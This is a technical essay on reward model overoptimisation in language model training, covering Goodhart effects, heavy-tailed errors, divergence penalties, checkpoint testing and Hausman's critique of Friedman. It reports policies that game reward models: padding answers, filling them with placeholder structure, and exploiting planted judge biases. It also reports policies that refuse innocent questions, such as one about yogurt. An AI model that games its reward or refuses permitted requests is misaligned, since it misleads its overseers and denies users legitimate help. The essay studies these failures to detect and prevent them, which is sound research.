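| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | −0.98 | 63% |

The figures for the perfect model and Model A leave out the faulty outputs, which would lower them by less than 0.01. The best of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. Model A's scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so its top score averages 3.55. Half of that is noise, which leaves 1.77. With Model B, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 samples is faulty, in which case it returns the best one. Otherwise it returns a faulty output, so its average is 0.37 × 2.51 − 0.63 × 3, or about −0.98.

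Model B is the better choice up to n = 10. Its true reward peaks at about 1.11 at n = 11, and by n = 60 the developer would do better to pick outputs at random.

The developer could not have spotted the problem from mean squared error either. It is 1 for Model A and only 0.64 for Model B, since an error of 8 on 1% of outputs contributes 0.01 × 64. The chi-squared bound on the average error of the selected outputs is therefore lower for Model B at every n. At n = 100, Model B overrates the outputs it selects by 5.1 on average, against a bound of 5.7, while Model A overrates its selections by only 1.8, against a bound of 7.1. Model B does worse because its errors are concentrated in the outputs that selection favors, while Model A's are spread over all outputs.

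A developer would learn more from reading Model B's mistakes than from its accuracy alone. In 2,000 random test pairs, about 40 would pair a faulty output with an ordinary one, and Model B would get nearly all of them wrong in the same way. But if the fault occurred in one output in 100,000, a test of that size would usually contain no examples of it. Best-of-100 would still be safe, because it could return a faulty output at most 0.1% of the time.

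Reinforcement learning offers no such protection. Suppose β is 0.5, all ordinary outputs have equal scores, and the reward model scores the one-in-100,000 fault 5 points higher. In the ideal solution, which weights outputs by e^(r/β), about 18% of outputs would be faulty.

### When accuracy does predict the gain

Model A secures 71% of the gain a perfect model would, whatever the value of n. If errors are independent normal noise with the same spread for every output, and true rewards are normal too, this share always equals the correlation ρ. Turning the accuracy formula round gives

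share of a perfect model's gain = sin(180° × (accuracy − 1/2))

A reward model with 60% accuracy gives 31% of the possible gain, one with 72% gives 64%, and one with 90% gives 95%. The shares are the same for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty if training reaches the ideal solution. At a KL divergence of K, a perfect reward model raises true reward by √(2K) standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can gain more than this when rewards are independent normal draws. A reward model with correlation ρ raises true reward by ρ√(2K) standard deviations.

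Under these assumptions, true reward rises more slowly than proxy reward but keeps rising, so overoptimisation never occurs. A more accurate reward model is always a better training target. Developers who choose reward models by accuracy alone in effect assume that all errors are of this kind. Wen and colleagues compared accuracy with best-of-n results and found that some real reward models don't fit this pattern.

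### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways that optimising a proxy can fail to achieve the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise their classification.

Model A is a case of regressional Goodhart. The proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. This kind of Goodhart seems the easiest to deal with, because someone who knows how noisy the proxy is can discount it. For Model A, the developer would halve every score. This corrects the estimate of how good the selected output will be, but the ranking stays the same, so the developer still chooses the same output. Discounting improves the choice only if some outputs have noisier scores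 than others.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches a range where the proxy and the goal are related differently. The word-counting reward model failed this way on answers over 300 words. Model B is similar, with scores that rise with true reward until the very top of the range. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because data from the ordinary range may contain no sign of them.

Causal Goodhart can occur without extreme values. A proxy and a goal may be correlated because they share a cause, so that changing one doesn't affect the other. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example, since informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A policy that padded its 150-word answers to 200 words would raise the word-counter's score and make the answers worse, even though 200 words is an ordinary length.

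In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the proxy to serve their own goal. Video makers who learn what a recommender rewards, for example, will produce more of it. The bounds above assume a fixed starting distribution, but the video makers change the catalogue the recommender selects from. A fault that was rare may be common by the time the platform next measures it.

Several of these effects can occur in one reward model, and they need different remedies. More comparisons of the same kind reduce random noise, but they would not have fixed the word-counter.

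### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso's *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. It shows that the penalty may fail if very large errors are not rare enough, which can happen when X has a heavy tail. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. A normal distribution has a light tail.

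They proved that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the starting policy, some other policy has an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. To construct it, pick a very large threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average, because the extra outputs have a proxy reward of at least t. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

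(c/t) × log( (c/t) / old probability of exceeding t )

Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³, and the policy must gain at least 10 points of proxy reward.

| Error threshold t | Old chance of a larger error | New chance | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100 million |

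In the second row, the new policy has almost the same behaviour and true reward as the old one, unless the rare outputs are enormously good or bad. Once in 100,000 outputs, it produces something that the reward model overrates by more than a million points. The change adds very little to a KL penalty. A larger β does not solve the problem, because the developer's objective would still favour a policy with an even higher threshold.

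With an exponential tail, where the original probability is e^(−t), the penalty stays near c however large t becomes. With a normal tail, it grows roughly as ct/2, so huge errors are not worth exploiting. This is why heavy tails are defined by comparison with the exponential function.

The theorem guarantees that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Training can reinforce only the outputs it samples, and it would practically never sample one with a probability of one in a billion billion. Kwa and colleagues accept that the result depends on how training proceeds, and that with an ordinary penalty true reward may well rise along with proxy reward. They worry more about runs that hold KL divergence at a fixed target, where they suspect a policy could keep raising its score by making its rare errors more extreme while the quality of its other outputs declines. Capping the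 reward prevents this failure, but it distorts the objective if the true reward itself has a heavy tail, as a stock trader's profits do.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging theorem. If true reward V and error X are independent and both have light tails, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true reward without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and the theorem fails under some natural ways of relaxing it. In a counterexample from the paper, true reward is a standard normal variable. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true reward, yet very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the true reward of the selected outputs tends to 0. It actually tends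 to 1, since mediocre outputs with true reward near 1 need a slightly smaller error to reach the same score, but their point stands because true reward never rises above 1.

The team examined two public reward models to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each model, and 16,000 chatbot responses with one of them, then looked for extreme scores. Most of the distributions looked close to normal, and one was ambiguous. They also searched directly for strings with very high scores. A policy that used the best string in 1% of its outputs would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chatbot and gain less than 0.03 in average score, so this error was not worth exploiting.

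That is evidence against heavy tails, but the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. If errors have light tails and are independent of true reward, overoptimisation should not happen, yet experiments with reward models have produced it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors are not independent, so that outputs with large errors also tend to be bad. Model B is an extreme case. Its scores never exceed 5 by more than a trivial margin, so a test for heavy tails would not detect its errors.

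El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops the theory without the independence assumption.

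### A guarantee based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires only that proxy and true reward have a known positive correlation r over what the starting policy does, and that the new policy does only things the starting policy has some chance of doing. It does not assume independence or normal distributions. It defines reward hacking as optimising a proxy with this correlation and ending up with less true reward than the starting policy had.

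Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the starting policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder, which has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the same inequality as before, moving to a new policy can raise the average remainder by at most √χ². Rearranging gives their theorem:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) )

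If the right-hand side is above zero, true reward must have risen. For Model A at n = 4, the proxy gain is 1.03 and χ² is 1.29, so the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.32, and the actual gain is 0.73. By n = 16, the guaranteed minimum has fallen to −0.20, although the actual gain has grown to 1.25.

The guarantee stops holding so early because it has to cover reward models like Model B. If Model B gives faulty outputs a score of 5, its correlation with true reward is 0.73, almost the same as Model A's 0.71. Correlation reflects the large errors that accuracy ignores, but it can be nearly the same whether errors are spread evenly over the outputs or concentrated among those with the highest scores. Calculating it also requires values for true reward, which comparisons alone do not provide.

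The theorem suggests penalising √χ² instead of KL divergence. In the heavy-tailed example, this would rule out both policies, since χ² is at least 100,000. The protection requires errors to have finite variance under the starting policy. If the tail is heavier than 1/t², the variance is infinite and r is undefined.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on a chatbot, using a large reward model in place of true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting policy scored 16.37 on the large model, and training without a penalty lowered that score to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty gave 16.81, and with the best chi-squared penalty 16.94. The 0.13 gap between the two penalties is small, given that results with the KL penalty varied by about 0.27 between runs.

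They found larger differences in tasks with many steps. In a simulator where an AI system gives insulin to diabetic patients, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the starting policy in every decision, but over time its patients' glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in how often the policy reached each situation improved on the starting policy, with either KL or chi-squared divergence, while penalising changes in individual decisions did not. The two approaches are the same for a chatbot that writes one response, but they differ for agents that take many actions in a row.

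Huang and colleagues also used a chi-squared penalty, in a method that selects among finished outputs. On a set of school maths problems, the share of correct answers under best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew. With their method the share did not fall, because beyond a certain point extra samples stopped raising the proxy reward.

### How much information a safe target needs

All the bounds so far depend on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent with no limit on that distance. It predicts the outcome of each course of action perfectly and picks the one with the highest proxy reward. They ask how much information about human preferences the proxy would have to contain for the result to be acceptable.

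Marklund and colleagues answer this by comparing two uninformed agents. One acts without knowing anything about the world or people's preferences, like a robot with an untrained neural network that falls over and lies there. It is useless but mostly harmless. The other understands the world perfectly and pursues an arbitrary goal, which could be disastrous. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, set between the performance levels of these two agents.

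Let ε be slightly more than the average true reward that the capable agent with the arbitrary goal achieves (the paper adds half a standard deviation), and let p be the highest chance that any particular outcome is achievable. Avoiding catastrophe then requires at least

(1/p) × [ V† log(V†/ε) + (1 − V†) log( (1 − V†)/(1 − ε) ) ]

bits of information, with logarithms to base 2. If V† = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the bracket is about 2.3 bits. If each outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the total is 2.3 million bits. A choice between two responses supplies at most one bit, so the developer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. The factor of 1/p arises because the proxy has to identify good outcomes without knowing which of them will turn out to be achievable.

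The main weakness is the assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one gives no information about any other. But reward models are useful because they generalise. The paper has a second theorem in which outcomes fall into groups, and the agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not between groups. The same formula holds, with p now the chance of achieving an outcome in a given group.

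Marklund and colleagues argue that p would still be tiny because similar outcomes tend to be achievable together or not at all, but that is doubtful for broad groups. The group "correct and clearly written answers" will contain something achievable for most questions, and with p near 1 the requirement falls back to a few bits. The theorem is a strong reason not to rely on a proxy that has to be taught each good outcome separately, but it does not establish how closely a given reward model resembles such a proxy.

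A follow-up paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), proposes a scale for how bad an outcome is. The top is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. The bottom is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, in which the benefits of past human effort are lost. A robot that knocks over a vase ends up just below the top. The scale adds a measure of severity to Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which counts any fall below the starting policy, however small, as reward hacking.

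In the first of these papers, Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information about preferences the developer can supply, some proxy, optimised at some level of pressure above zero, does better than the uninformed starting point. The theorem assumes that a KL penalty keeps the agent close to its starting behaviour, and that some of the equally promising uninformed policies are in fact better than others. It gives no method for finding the right level of pressure for a particular reward model, so the developer has to experiment.

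## Testing the model under the optimisation it will face

A developer can find out how much optimisation a reward model can take by optimising against it in steps and checking the results independently. In reinforcement learning, this means saving copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. Each checkpoint answers the same prompts, which should be absent from training. The developer scores the answers with the reward model and by an independent standard, such as a panel of raters. Both scores usually rise at first. If the independent score then levels off or falls while the reward model's score keeps climbing, overoptimisation has begun, and the developer should use a checkpoint from before that point or repair the reward model.

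Best-of-n is cheaper to test because one pool of answers covers every n. Suppose the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the developer ranks them by proxy reward. In a random subset of n answers, the one ranked i-th in the pool comes top if the subset contains it and the other n − 1 all rank below it. The probability of this is

C(N − i, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the independent scores with these weights gives the expected result of best-of-n for any n up to N.

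Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, ran the test on an 8-billion-parameter policy they were training to answer medical questions. A small AI judge provided the reward by checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one graded the policy's answers to 1,000 prompts from a different medical test. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

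Yang and colleagues draw no conclusion from the size of the gap, since one judge may be more lenient. Constant leniency would shift a judge's curve up or down, but it could not make one curve fall while the other rises. The stronger judge's errors might still have changed as the policy changed, so the team also looked at the answers. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, which met the criteria for structure but added little content.

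The team then tried hiding a random part of the criteria at each training step. This mainly slowed the decline after the peak and had little effect on the best score a run reached. A developer who tests every 20 steps and keeps the best checkpoint would therefore benefit much less from this method than one who trains for a fixed time.

### A large reward model in place of people

The method goes back to Gao and colleagues, who wanted to measure overoptimisation precisely but could not afford the human ratings. In place of human raters, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and then optimised policies against the smaller models. They defined the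 gold model's score as the true reward, so they could measure the true reward for as many outputs as they liked.

They found that the gain in gold reward, R, followed a simple curve for each method. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy,

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α reflects how fast optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly that benefit wears off. The team chose these formulas because they fitted better than the others it tried. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold close to the starting policy, because its slope becomes infinite there.

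Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n it lies at d = α/2β, and for reinforcement learning at d = e^(α/β − 1). If x is the distance travelled as a multiple of the distance to the peak, the share of the peak gain that the policy has is 1 − (x − 1)² for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning. The coefficients drop out, so the same table applies to every reward model that follows the curves:

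| KL divergence, as a multiple of its value at the peak | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

Stopping too early does little harm compared with stopping too late. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies, or how far to trust the independent standard, can stop at a quarter of the peak's estimated divergence and still keep most of the gain.

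Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so their gains lasted longer. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but going through the same data four times did not. Weak evidence also suggested that two reward models with the same loss on held-out data would withstand optimisation equally well at n = 1,000, whatever their size. This gives some support to held-out tests, although all these reward models had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model.

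In these experiments, the KL penalty did less than its usual justification suggests. At a given distance from the policy's starting point, it raised the proxy reward but did not measurably change the gold reward. It also made the policy settle closer to that starting point, much as stopping the run early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that these results may be sensitive to the training settings. If they hold generally, developers have to find the right penalty strength by testing, just as they do the right moment to stop.

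Testing a small policy may be enough to locate the peak for a larger one. The only two policy sizes tested, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. *SimHack* (2026) extends the idea to policies that learn to write code. It uses a few smaller training runs to predict when cheating of a kind the developer can already detect will start to dominate a planned run. For held-out training plans, its prediction of when this typically starts was off by 11.3%. This could save a developer from running the full test on every plan, but it doesn't help with faults that nobody has learned to detect.

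### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

The same problem arises in methods that don't use a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC, which train the policy directly on people's choices using different loss functions. They trained policies of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, with seven settings for how far each policy could move from its starting point. As an independent standard, they had GPT-4 compare the policies' summaries with ones written by people.

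With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. The least constrained runs often did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well. IPO was less prone to overoptimisation than the other two methods, and the largest policy trained with it showed little or none.

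A policy trained with DPO implies a score for every response, so it has a held-out accuracy like any reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found no visible relation between that accuracy and the win rate among policies of the same size. Developers therefore also need to test the policy's outputs in steps.

### What more data buys

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. In their theory, there is a fixed stock of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. If the developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

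σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The limit from K applies even to a perfect reward model. The limit from M comes from counting responses, since M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt at hand. The data carry no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 log m) above their mean, which gives the formula apart from the added 1. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with well-chosen comparisons, a reward model can achieve a gain of the same order, even if raters' choices are noisy.

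The gain therefore grows as the square root of K or of the logarithm of M, whichever is smaller. Aouad and colleagues advise setting K at about log(pM), because a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so ten times the data justifies drawing about ten times as many samples.

Collecting more of that data raises the ceiling on the gain only modestly. If p is 1 and we ignore the constants, the ceiling grows with the square root of log M. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises log M from 9.2 to 11.5, so the ceiling rises by about 12% for ten times the labelling cost. If only one response in 100 suits a given prompt, pM goes from 100 to 1,000 and the ceiling rises by 22%, from a lower starting level.

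To test the formula, the team used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A fixed policy wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each reward model, they found the value of n at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward, and plotted these peaks against the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for one in √M and 57.1% for one in M.

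A line in log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the results for that model don't distinguish between the two forms. The results for the two larger models favour the square root. The law also held when the team added noise that reversed a third of the labels, and when they reweighted the sampled responses to imitate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

The fitted line includes a constant that the theory lacks, so the 12% is idealised, not a forecast for a particular reward model. The team increased the data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so part of the improvement may come from more varied prompts. They did not use human labels or train a policy. The theory also doesn't explain the decline after the peak, because an upper limit on the gain is compatible with any result below it. A developer can use the law to judge whether more labels are worth buying,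 but still needs the staged test to know when to stop optimising.

### Choosing an independent standard

The staged test is only as reliable as the standard it uses. The four main options for that standard differ widely in cost, and each can fail in a different way.

| Standard | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gold model | Moderate; about 20 times the training judge's cost for Yang and colleagues | May share the reward model's errors, or make new ones as the policy changes |
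| Second reward model of similar size | Low | Often learned from similar data, and may itself be the one that is wrong |
| Checkable answers | Very low per answer, but someone must write and maintain the checks | Cover only some tasks, and the checks can be wrong or out of date |
| Fresh human ratings | High | Slow and noisy, and raters can be misled |

A gold model takes too much compute to score every response during training, but developers can use it for occasional checks, provided they keep it out of training so that it remains independent. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using a judge with 235 billion parameters only for evaluation. The paper also reports how often this judge found cheating among the outputs that the training reward ranked above the starting policy's. A high figure points to a fault in the reward, whereas a general count of bad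 outputs may include mistakes that the reward never encouraged.

A second reward model of similar size can be enough to expose a fault. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained policies to balance harmlessness against helpfulness. When harmlessness had most of the weight, the policies refused to answer innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, while another harmlessness model, not used in training, gave them negative scores.

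A reader can't tell from the disagreement alone which model is wrong, but can tell by reading the question about yogurt. Finding the problem also depended on the choice of prompts, since it did not appear on a second dataset where the questions really were harmful and refusing was correct. Lee and colleagues also rescored the outputs of several competing training methods. One method taught a policy to write responses matching target reward scores. Its outputs scored well under the training reward models, but their scores collapsed under the held-out ones.

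Two reward models trained on the same raters' choices may share the raters' mistakes, such as preferring answers with dead web links. If they do, their scores will rise together during optimisation. A second model is most useful when its labels come from different people or a different method of judging.

Tasks with checkable answers avoid this dependence on raters' tastes. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents to carry out tasks on a computer, using reward models to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. They also checked the results with written rules that, for instance, read a file or a setting. Over 75 training steps, the pass rate rose by 30.1 points according to one reward model, but by only 5.1 points according to the rules. At the start, that reward model's pass rate was 7.4 points lower than the rules', so a check before training would have suggested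 that it tended to be too strict. By the end, its pass rate was 17.7 points higher.

The rules made mistakes as well. Wan and colleagues looked at 71 recorded attempts on which the rules and an AI judge disagreed. People who rechecked the attempts blind sided with the AI judge more often than with the rules. A rule may reject a valid solution its author didn't think of. It may also become outdated, for example when a task asks for the name of a company's chief executive and the company appoints a new one. For open-ended requests, such as drawing a picture, there may be no rule to write.

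The independent standard has to cover the kind of task on which the policy is training, because an existing general benchmark can miss a decline on that task. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with faults planted in an AI judge, such as a bias towards answers that praise themselves. Policies learned to exploit several of these faults and did worse on tests from the same subject area as their training, but some of them lost very little on the general chat test Arena-Hard.

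Human ratings come closest to what the developer wants to know. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three robot reward models with people's judgements of the robots' attempts. On simple tasks, such as picking up an object and placing it, the reward models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs as people did. On tasks that required using a tool, agreement fell to between 52% and 62%. In one recording, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid, while all three models' scores kept rising. Human ratings are especially expensive for robots because someone has to run a real robot before anyone can judge the result.

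For a chatbot, the difficulty is the number of human ratings needed. With N independent comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 1/√N. Measuring it to within 2 points therefore takes 2,500 comparisons per checkpoint, or 50,000 for 20 checkpoints. A developer can reduce this number by tracking every checkpoint with a gold model and collecting human ratings only for the starting policy and a few checkpoints near the apparent peak.

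### Is this the test Friedman wanted?

The staged test is still a test by prediction, so a defender of Friedman can fairly count it as a success for his rule. Gao and colleagues' prediction for n = 60,000 is a good example, since they had chosen the formula for its fit and had no theory to derive it from.

The result applies only to the conditions of the test. In two of the experiments with planted faults, the policy never learned to exploit the fault, perhaps because it rarely produced the behaviour that would have earned the extra reward. With longer training, it might have. Gao and colleagues warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and that the curves may not hold for more capable ones.

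A harder problem for the defender is that a gold model is also a proxy. An economist can check a predicted wheat price against the actual price, but a developer who uses a gold model is comparing one prediction of people's preferences with another, and both may be wrong in the same way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot detect a mismatch between the labels and what people really want. Human ratings can be wrong too. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. More ratings of the same kind would also have been favourable.

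The standard also becomes less informative each time a developer uses it to make a choice. Suppose a developer tests 20 reward models whose policies are equally good, and each policy's independent score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest score will be about 1.9 points too high, or about 2.7 points with 200 candidates. This is regressional Goodhart again, with the gold score now as the target. Aouad and colleagues trace the square root in their law to a 2016 analysis by Daniel Russo and James Zou of the bias that arises when people choose what to report after looking at the data. Their experiment has a little of this bias too, since they picked the best n on the same prompts they used to report the gain.

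Scoring the winner again on new prompts removes the error that came from chance, but not a fault in the gold model. If the gold model overrates confident answers, a developer who revises the reward model 200 times and keeps the version with the best gold score will tend to end up with one that encourages confidence. The final check therefore has to use a standard that played no part in the earlier choices, such as ratings from people who have not yet judged any of the policies. If the policy fails that check and the developer revises the reward model again, the developer will need another unused standard to check the next version.

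## Inspecting what the model responds to

Staged tests cover only a sample of a reward model's behaviour. A developer can also study what raises and lowers the scores, and use that to predict how the model will score untested answers. Friedman seemed to rule this out when he called the realism of a theory's assumptions irrelevant to its worth. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992) that Friedman's conclusion rested on a bad inference.

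### The used car

Hausman uses the example of buying a used car to argue against Friedman's view that only a hypothesis's predictions matter. In Hausman's reconstruction, Friedman reasons that a good hypothesis correctly predicts the phenomena it is meant to cover, so the only test of a hypothesis is whether it does this, and everything else about it, including its assumptions, is irrelevant. By the same reasoning, a good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably, so the only test is to drive it, and nothing a mechanic finds under the hood matters. Hausman's objection is that a buyer who believed this could easily be sold a bad car.

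The mistake is in the second step. A road test would be enough to judge the car only if it covered all the driving the car will ever do. It covers only a few miles, so a worn brake pad matters to the buyer even if the car stopped perfectly today. Hausman thinks inspection is most useful after a breakdown or before using the car in new conditions. Training a policy puts a reward model in new conditions, and they are harsher than those most cars face because training favours outputs that the reward model overrates.

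He also limits the case for inspection. A car that has run for seven years without trouble needs less inspection than an unknown one, and a broken air conditioner doesn't matter in Alaska. A good mechanic judges which faults matter for the intended use.

An instrumentalist can reply that inspection matters only as a means to better predictions. The mechanic's report matters because it improves the buyer's forecast of how the car will drive. Elliott Sober's *Instrumentalism Revisited* (1999) defines instrumentalism as the view that predictive accuracy is the only thing that matters in the end, so simplicity and other virtues count only as means to it. Reiss's *Idealization and the Aims of Economics* (2012) defends instrumentalism in economics partly on the ground that truth is redundant once we have usefulness.

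This reply is correct, but it concedes Hausman's point. He accepts Friedman's goal for the sake of argument and denies only that a record of past predictions is the sole evidence about future ones. Lehtinen counts the car analogy among the reasons most methodologists have abandoned instrumentalism, but someone who holds Sober's version can consistently look under the hood.

Under this reply, a finding about a reward model counts only if it implies something about how the model will score some answer or how a policy trained on those scores will turn out. Mechanics meet this standard easily because they have seen thousands of worn parts and the breakdowns that followed, but nobody has a comparable record for neural networks.

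Friedman came close to conceding the point when he allowed that assumptions can supply indirect evidence for a theory, and that people must sometimes judge a theory before a decisive test is possible. Picchio reports in *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered* that this part of the essay was new in its second draft, and that the historian J. Daniel Hammond credits the change to criticism from Arthur Burns and George Stigler. Picchio adds that Friedman himself examined a theory's assumptions in 1968. The Phillips curve was predicting well at the time, but he objected to its assumptions about what workers believed, which his strict rule would have made irrelevant.

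Sometimes a developer can inspect a model without new data. *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* compares two common kinds of model. A polynomial's predictions head towards infinity beyond the data used to fit it, while a decision tree, which sorts cases into groups and predicts each group's average, never predicts a value outside the range of outcomes in that data. Anyone who knows which formula a model uses can therefore predict how it will behave on extreme inputs. A reward model's formula has billions of terms, so a developer needs other ways to find out what it responds to.

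### Equal accuracy from different models

Friedman noted that many hypotheses fit the same evidence, and he called the choice among them partly arbitrary. A similar problem arises in machine learning. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about equally good held-out performance. The choice among these models can be random, since it may depend on the random seed, the number that fixes such things as the model's starting weights.

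Some failures come from the training data and persist after retraining with another seed. D'Amour and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did help predict the diagnosis, so the most accurate model possible on that data would use them.

A team can tell the two situations apart by training several copies that differ only in their random seeds and giving each a stress test, a set of inputs designed to probe one behaviour. If every copy fails in the same way, the team probably needs different data. If some copies pass, the training data didn't determine the behaviour, and the team may be able to keep a copy that passes without losing held-out accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues found such variation between copies in all the applications they tried, from medical imaging to health records.

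Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran this kind of experiment on reward models. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes. The five differed only in their random seed, which also determined which part of a large body of text each one read. They then trained each one five times on the same human choices, producing 25 reward models per size and task. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, average held-out accuracy was 71.4% on summaries and 69.2% on helpful chat, with standard deviations of only 0.8 and 0.6 points.

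In best-of-16 sampling, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different responses more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. (Random picks would differ 94% of the time.) Reward models from other pretraining runs also scored a pick much lower than the model that had made it, so the disagreements were probably not just between nearly equal responses. Models from the same pretraining run scored the pick higher, which suggests that they shared some of the same errors. As reinforcement learning went on, the reward models' rankings of the policy's responses agreed less, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

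A developer can use such disagreement as a warning without collecting human ratings. Averaging the scores also helps. Summaries chosen by best-of-n with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy's output 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Averaging the scores of five such models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and using five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%.

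### Learning a correlate of the goal

Reward models can also agree and all be wrong. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a well-known example from CoinRun, a video game used in AI research. The coin was always on the right during training, and the agents learned to run right instead of to get the coin. If reward models were fitted to people's choices between recordings of that game, one that rewarded reaching the coin and one that rewarded reaching the right-hand side would have the same held-out accuracy as long as the coin was also on the right in the held-out recordings.

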